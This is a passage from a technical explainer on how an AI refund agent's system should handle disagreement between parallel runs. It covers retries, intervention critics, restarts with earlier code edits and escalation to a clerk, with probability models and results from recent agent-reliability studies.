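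*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as a two-track process, in which some people get decisions made with an AI system's help and others get unaided human ones. Whether the second track is worse depends on how the reviewer handles the case. A clerk who reads the other language may make better decisions for those customers than the agent would, though more slowly, while one who doesn't may simply approve the agent's translation and its refund.

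Lowering the threshold for the smaller group would shorten its wait but let more wrong refunds through. The 2020 paper found that withholding answers can still work well when a model is equally accurate for every group before any filtering, so improving the agent in the other language would help more than adjusting the trigger. To detect the problem, the shop would also need a separate, larger sample of agreed requests in that language. A random sample of 100 agreed requests would contain only about five, too few to tell an error rate of 30% from one of 7%.

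## When should disagreement trigger an automatic retry?

When runs disagree, a clerk can bring in knowledge that the agent lacks, which a new run of the same agent usually can't do. An automatic retry also adds another answer without showing whether it is better than the last. A retry looks cheaper, though, because another run costs cents and a clerk's review costs dollars.

### Technical faults and wrong decisions

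Ordinary software often retries failed requests. If the order database times out, the same search will probably work a few seconds later. The error code identifies the failed call, so the system can repeat that call and keep the rest of the run. A wrong decision produces no error code. A 55-dollar refund is a valid payment whether or not the policy allows it, and repeating the call would only send the money again. To correct the amount, the agent has to redo some of its reasoning.

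Even a technical retry needs care when the call changes something. If a payment call times out, the service may never have received the request, or it may have made the payment and the reply was lost. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, consider a retry safe only if there is evidence that the action didn't happen, if repeating it changes nothing, or if the service discards duplicates. An idempotency key lets the service discard duplicates, but a key derived from the request's text won't match if the agent rewrites the request and the new version differs. The paper cites UndoBench, a benchmark in which naive retries after a lost reply duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

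A technical fault can also look like a wrong answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and write code. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request and ended the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A program that compares parallel runs would count such an answer as disagreement, so it should check each run for errors before comparing answers, and retry only the runs that have them.

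Retrying does not fix some faults. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, deliberately broke some agents' tools and found that a retry returned the same broken result. Stopping was more useful in those cases. A limit on repeated actions ended looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

### How many failures can a second attempt fix?

Suppose the shop has a perfect check, which flags every wrong refund but doesn't reveal the right amount. As in the earlier model, the agent always gets 60% of requests right, always gets 8% wrong, and gets the other 32% right in 70% of runs. A single run fails on 17.6 requests in 100, made up of the 8 consistent errors and 9.6 of the mixed requests. One retry fixes 70% of the 9.6, or 6.7, and none of the 8, so it fixes 38% of the failures. Somebody who knew only the overall success rate of 82.4% and assumed that attempts were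 independent would expect the retry to fix 82%.

Real agents show a similar gap. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 100 HotpotQA questions and calculated how often at least one of two attempts was right, which is the success rate a retry with a perfect check would achieve. The share of failures that such a retry would fix can be worked out from their success rates.

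| Model | Right in one run | Failures fixed by a second attempt | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 26% | 57% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 23% | 70% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 31% | 64% |

Failures cluster on particular tasks. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 of them every time and 28 never. Overall, 32% of its runs failed, and those 28 tasks account for almost 60% of the failures.

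Further retries run into the same limit. In the shop's model, each failed attempt makes it more likely that the request is one the agent always gets wrong.

| Retry | Failures remaining before it, per 100 requests | Chance that it succeeds | Failures fixed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17.6 | 38% | 38% |
| Second | 10.9 | 19% | 50% |
| Third | 8.9 | 7% | 53% |
| Fourth | 8.3 | 2% | 54% |

Each retry is less likely to succeed than the last, so retries eventually stop being worth their cost. If a run costs C and a review costs R, another retry is worthwhile only while its chance of success is above C / R. With a 50-cent run and an 8-dollar review, that threshold is about 6%, so the shop should retry up to three times and then call the clerk. If a run costs 2 dollars, the threshold is 25% and only the first retry is worthwhile. Delays to the customer would reduce the number of worthwhile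 retries further.

Another reason to limit attempts is that the check is imperfect. If it passes 5% of wrong answers and the agent proposes a different wrong answer each time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts will pass.

Disagreement could help the shop choose which requests to retry. In the shop's model, only the mixed requests make the copies disagree, and those are the ones where a new run can change the answer. But the shop still needs the check, because if it throws away one answer to a mixed request and accepts the next without checking it, the new answer has the same 70% chance of being right as the old one.

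### What happens if the system retries until two copies agree?

One shortcut is to use agreement as the check. The system runs two copies of the agent and accepts their answer if they match. Otherwise it discards both answers and runs two more copies, repeating until a pair agrees.

Consider a request on which the agent gives the right answer in 30% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 70%. Both copies are right with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and both are wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. They differ the remaining 42% of the time, and the system tries again. The answer it finally accepts is therefore right with probability

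0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 15.5%

A single run would have been right 30% of the time. A stricter rule, which reruns all three copies until they match, lowers the chance of a right answer to 7.3%. If the system instead keeps the earlier answers and stops as soon as two match, the chance is 21.6%, the same as with a majority vote among three.

With two possible answers, and p as the probability of the right one, waiting for a matching pair gives

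p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Retrying when runs disagree raises accuracy on requests that the agent gets right more than half the time and lowers it on requests that the agent gets right less than half the time. For example, it can raise accuracy on a request from 70% to 84.5%.

Many disagreements are probably of that favourable kind. In Mehta's HotpotQA data, the majority answer was right more often than not even when three copies disagreed. Retrying until the copies agree could therefore raise average accuracy and still do harm on questions where the agent leans the wrong way. A single comparison would have sent 42% of cases like the 30–70 request to the clerk. After enough retries, none of those cases reach the clerk, and most end in a wrong refund that two copies support.

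A system that retries after disagreement needs evidence other than agreement for accepting the new answer, such as a test of the code or a calculation of the shipping deduction. Without such evidence, the system should fix the number of attempts in advance and record every answer. If the first two runs disagree and the next two both match one of them, three of the four runs gave the same amount, so the agreement score is 0.75 rather than 1.

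### What should change in the new run?

Repeating a request unchanged produces a new attempt, even at a temperature of zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of Qwen3-32B as a programming agent. Half of the pairs of runs had diverged by the 9th token at the default temperature, and by the 32nd at zero. But the new run has the same tendencies and uses the same sources as the old one.

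Changing the prompt can help if the system can determine what to tell the agent. Dubey used small models on tasks where an agent looks up figures and reports a total. Simple programs recalculated the total from the agent's lookup results and checked whether it had made every required lookup. When a check failed, the system returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. The table gives the share of 55 failed runs that each version rescued.

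| What the agent learned | Runs rescued | Model calls per rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 14.7 |
| Which check had failed | 45% | 6.4 |
| That it should check its work again | 36% | 5.8 |
| Which check had failed, with the figures | 36% | 8.1 |
| That it should use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

Naming the failed check was the only version that clearly beat a plain retry after Dubey corrected for the number of versions tested. Messages with figures did not clearly beat it, even though nearly half of them contained the right total, so revealing the answer doesn't explain the gains. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%, partly because the checks never flagged a correct run. Disagreement between runs is less precise than a failed check, since it can show that two runs charged different amounts for shipping but not which amount is wrong.

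New evidence is a better remedy when the runs have read the same misleading source. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) found that parallel search agents often begin with nearly the same query, retrieve overlapping documents and fail together. Generating a larger pool of first queries and starting the runs from the most varied ones raised the share of multi-fact questions with at least one right answer by five to seven percentage points. Someone still has to pick out that answer, and the experiment didn't test retries. The shop's equivalent would be a retry that reads the payment team's current rules instead of the policy page.

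A retry can also switch to a stronger model, as Atropos does when it predicts that the small model will fail.

A retry can keep part of the old run, which saves money but may also preserve the mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues used an AI model to assess 95 failed runs. By its assessment, returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping. Nobody reran the tasks to test these assessments. In 34 runs, the system had already attempted a fix, usually a new plan or a retry, but never fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action without correcting the false belief behind it.

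Choosing where to restart is also hard. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed on where the mistake occurred more often than any other pair of AI judges, but they did so in only 21 of 57 runs.

### When does stepping in do more harm than good?

Interrupting an unfinished run can ruin one that was going well. Vasudev and colleagues measured this risk with a critic, a small language model that estimates the chance of failure as the agent works. They trained it on 7,636 steps from HotpotQA and GAIA runs, labelled by whether each run eventually succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.94 on only 21 new tasks from the same benchmarks, well above what disagreement between parallel runs usually achieves.

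When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system intervened. In one version, it undid the last action and let the agent try again. In the other, it let the action stand and added a warning. Vasudev and colleagues tested each version with and without a correction to the critic's probabilities, making four variants. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions. The table gives success rates, averaged over two or three repetitions.

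| Benchmark | Model | No intervention | Range over the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50% to 55% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67% to 70% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35% to 38% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 19% | 9% to 14% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34% | 23% to 31% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 47% | 12% to 17% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 6% | 7% to 9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 15% | 13% to 16% |
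| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16% | 15% to 17% |

No version did better than doing nothing on HotpotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax's success rate fell by 25 points or more. The smaller losses on GAIA could be due to chance, since 30 tasks are only enough to reliably detect changes of about 12 points or more. The clearest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, and Vasudev and colleagues treat even that as indicating the direction of the effect rather than its precise size.

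In one example, the agent had to name the star of the TV series *Roseanne* who appears in the film *Scream 2*. It had the answer at once, but the critic objected, so the agent began to search. The search triggered another intervention, and after 18 steps the agent still had not answered. On HotpotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

All the harm that Vasudev and colleagues counted came from runs in which the agent would have been right within its first two steps if left alone. They recommend not intervening that early, which is when the original proposal to compare copies would have acted. Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA was 53% when interventions were allowed only after step 5, compared with 51% with the ordinary critic and 57% with no intervention. Intervening at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, so the critic's predictions made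 little difference to the damage.

The condition for a benefit needs only three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by

p r − (1 − p) d

This is positive when p r > d − p d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p (r + d) > d, so intervention helps only if

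p > d / (r + d)

If an intervention rescues failures at the same rate as it disrupts successes, it helps only when the agent fails more than half the time. In a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the intervention rescued about 12% of failures and disrupted about 56% of successes, so the agent had to fail on more than 82% of tasks for it to help. The agent failed on 89%, which gives a predicted gain of 4.7 percentage points, the same gain the best version in the pilot achieved. The prediction was calculated from the same runs, so it isn't an independent forecast, but the full test on 202 tasks also showed small gains for Qwen.

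Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning on any intervention. The resulting estimate of d can be very rough, because at a success rate of 11%, 50 tasks produce only about five successes per repetition that an intervention could disrupt.

Their published counts of rescues and disruptions also need caution. For HotpotQA and GAIA combined, an appendix lists 58 rescues and 13 disruptions for GLM, and 66 and 31 for Qwen. With that many more rescues than disruptions, both models' success rates should have risen, but no version raised them. For MiniMax, the counts are almost equal (61 and 62), but the text gives a ratio of 7.3 disruptions for every rescue. The measured success rates are better evidence, and a designer should measure r and d on the agent in question.

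Letting two runs finish and choosing between them has more potential than intervening during a run. If the critic had intervened only on runs that were going to fail, MiniMax's success rate on HotpotQA would have risen from 64% to 68%. A perfect choice between two finished runs would have raised it to 75%. Qwen's success rate would have risen from 57% to 65% with intervention and 68% with a perfect choice. Choosing correctly is still an unsolved problem. When one run was right and the other wrong, the critic picked the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

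### Restarting with the earlier edits

When a programming agent stops halfway, a new run can inspect its code changes without reading its reasoning. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make restarts less wasteful. Its trigger is a trained monitor that watches a single run rather than comparing parallel runs. The monitor estimates the chance of failure from the bug report, the last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code.

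When the alarm fires, the same model starts again with a fresh budget. It receives the earlier edits as an optional package, which is off by default and described in the instructions as an unverified lead. The model can inspect, apply or ignore the package. Wang, Lyu and colleagues chose this design after noticing that written summaries of a failed attempt led the new run to repeat the same faulty reasoning.

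The test covered 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with five runs each. Without the alarm, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of tasks. At the most lenient setting, the alarm could stop up to about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. The counts below follow from the reported percentages.

| Per 100 runs of Qwen3.6-27B | Restart from scratch | Restart with earlier edits offered |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs that the alarm stopped | 22.8 | 22.8 |
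| Successes gained by restarting them | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Successful runs that the alarm stopped | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Successes lost by restarting them | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Final success rate | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

Restarting from scratch rescued only slightly more runs than it lost. Offering the new run the old run's edits rescued more, but its larger benefit was losing fewer of the runs that the alarm had stopped by mistake. It also used more tokens, because the old run had to continue until its edits were complete. Restarts lost 8.8% of the wrongly stopped runs when the system waited for the edits, and 18.8% when it stopped the old run immediately. Each additional solved task took about as many tokens as eight ordinary runs when the edits were offered, and about 90 when the new run started from scratch.

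The threshold from the previous experiment also applies to the stopped runs alone, with p as the share that would have failed. When retries started from scratch, r was 20.2% and d was 27.5%, which puts the threshold at 58%. Of the stopped runs, 58.8% would have failed, just enough for retrying to break even. When retries started with the edits, the threshold was only 23%.

Most of Mehta's disagreement alarms would fall below the higher limit, since only Gemini's was right more than half the time. Nobody has measured r and d for restarts from scratch on those questions, but if they were the same, restarts would help only Gemini. The lower limit may be unattainable, because a factual question leaves no code edits to carry over.

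With a stricter alarm, set to a 10% target for false alarms, retries with the edits raised success to 69.8% and used 30.3% more tokens. Retries from scratch raised it to 67.2% and used 17.8% more. Two other models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-31B, gained 3 to 4 points with the edits and 1.4 to 2.6 from scratch. Wang, Lyu and colleagues also tried having Claude Sonnet 4 send corrective feedback to the agent while the run continued. This raised the smaller Qwen model's success by 4.2 points and lowered the larger one's by 3.2. These results all come from one benchmark and one simple agent framework.

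### Experiments that act on disagreement

Several systems use disagreement to decide what an agent does next, but none of those below starts a task again because its copies disagree.

*Don't Overthink It* (2026) comes closest to testing automatic retries triggered by disagreement. Before each step, the agent generates several candidates for the next action. In the refund case, it might generate four possible next steps before opening the policy. If enough candidates match, the agent carries out that action. Otherwise it generates more, one at a time, until enough agree or it reaches a cap, and then takes the most common candidate. Compared with always voting among four or eight candidates, the method was equally accurate and saved money by making far fewer model calls. But because it only adds candidates until enough agree, a wrong action that the agent tends to generate will usually still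 be chosen.

*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) has a programming agent generate 16 candidates at each step. While the agent is exploring the project, the system favours an action unlike the recent ones. Once several candidates propose edits, it favours a candidate that resembles the others. *ExComm* (2026) runs four agents in parallel, looks for factual conflicts between them as they work, and changes their plans when several follow the same line of reasoning. Both methods steer unfinished runs, so neither measures what a fresh attempt would achieve after finished runs disagree.

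Disagreement can also serve as a training signal. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, compare two runs step by step. A pair of equivalent actions scores 0, a contradictory pair scores 1, and an unclear pair scores 0.5. The total is

d₀ + γ d₁ + γ² d₂ + …

where dₜ is the score at step t and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. A small network learns to predict the average total from the current state, so a live system could estimate future disagreement from a single run. Abichandani and colleagues used the prediction as a reward when training Qwen models. The models' progress varied less between runs in seven of eight tests, and their final task progress improved in all eight. They note that an agent can also fail consistently, and they did not use the score to trigger retries.

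A direct test would run several copies of an agent and, on the tasks where they disagree, compare four responses: keeping the majority answer, retrying unchanged, retrying with new evidence, and sending the case to a person. It would have to give each response the same budget and count both the wrong answers it corrected and the right answers it lost.

### Choosing a response

The table below applies the evidence to a system whose copies can only propose actions. A retry before the payment does no damage by itself there, so reversibility matters mainly for deciding what to accept. How easy a mistake is to undo depends partly on how easy it is to notice, since a customer who receives 15 dollars too much may never mention it. Nobody has tested the table as a whole, and the shop should base the retry limit on its own costs and success rates.

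An independent check here means a check that uses evidence from outside the copies. Where the table says to escalate if the stakes justify it, the review rule from the previous section applies.

| Situation | Action is easy to undo | Action is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A copy stops because of a technical fault | Retry that copy | Find out whether any action went through, then retry that copy |
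| The copies agree, even if their steps differ | Accept, and have a person check a random sample | Accept, or escalate if the stakes justify it |
| The copies understand the request differently | Ask the user | Ask the user and confirm the action before taking it |
| The copies propose different actions and an independent check is available | Accept a proposal that passes. If none does, retry once and name the failed check, then escalate | Do the same, but escalate if the check covers only part of the decision |
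| The copies propose different actions and no independent check is available | Accept the majority proposal if errors are cheap, otherwise escalate | Escalate without retrying |
| The copies still disagree after the permitted retry | Escalate with all the proposals | Escalate with all the proposals |
| A tool keeps failing or the copies repeat the same steps | Stop and report the fault | Stop, report the fault and list any actions already taken |
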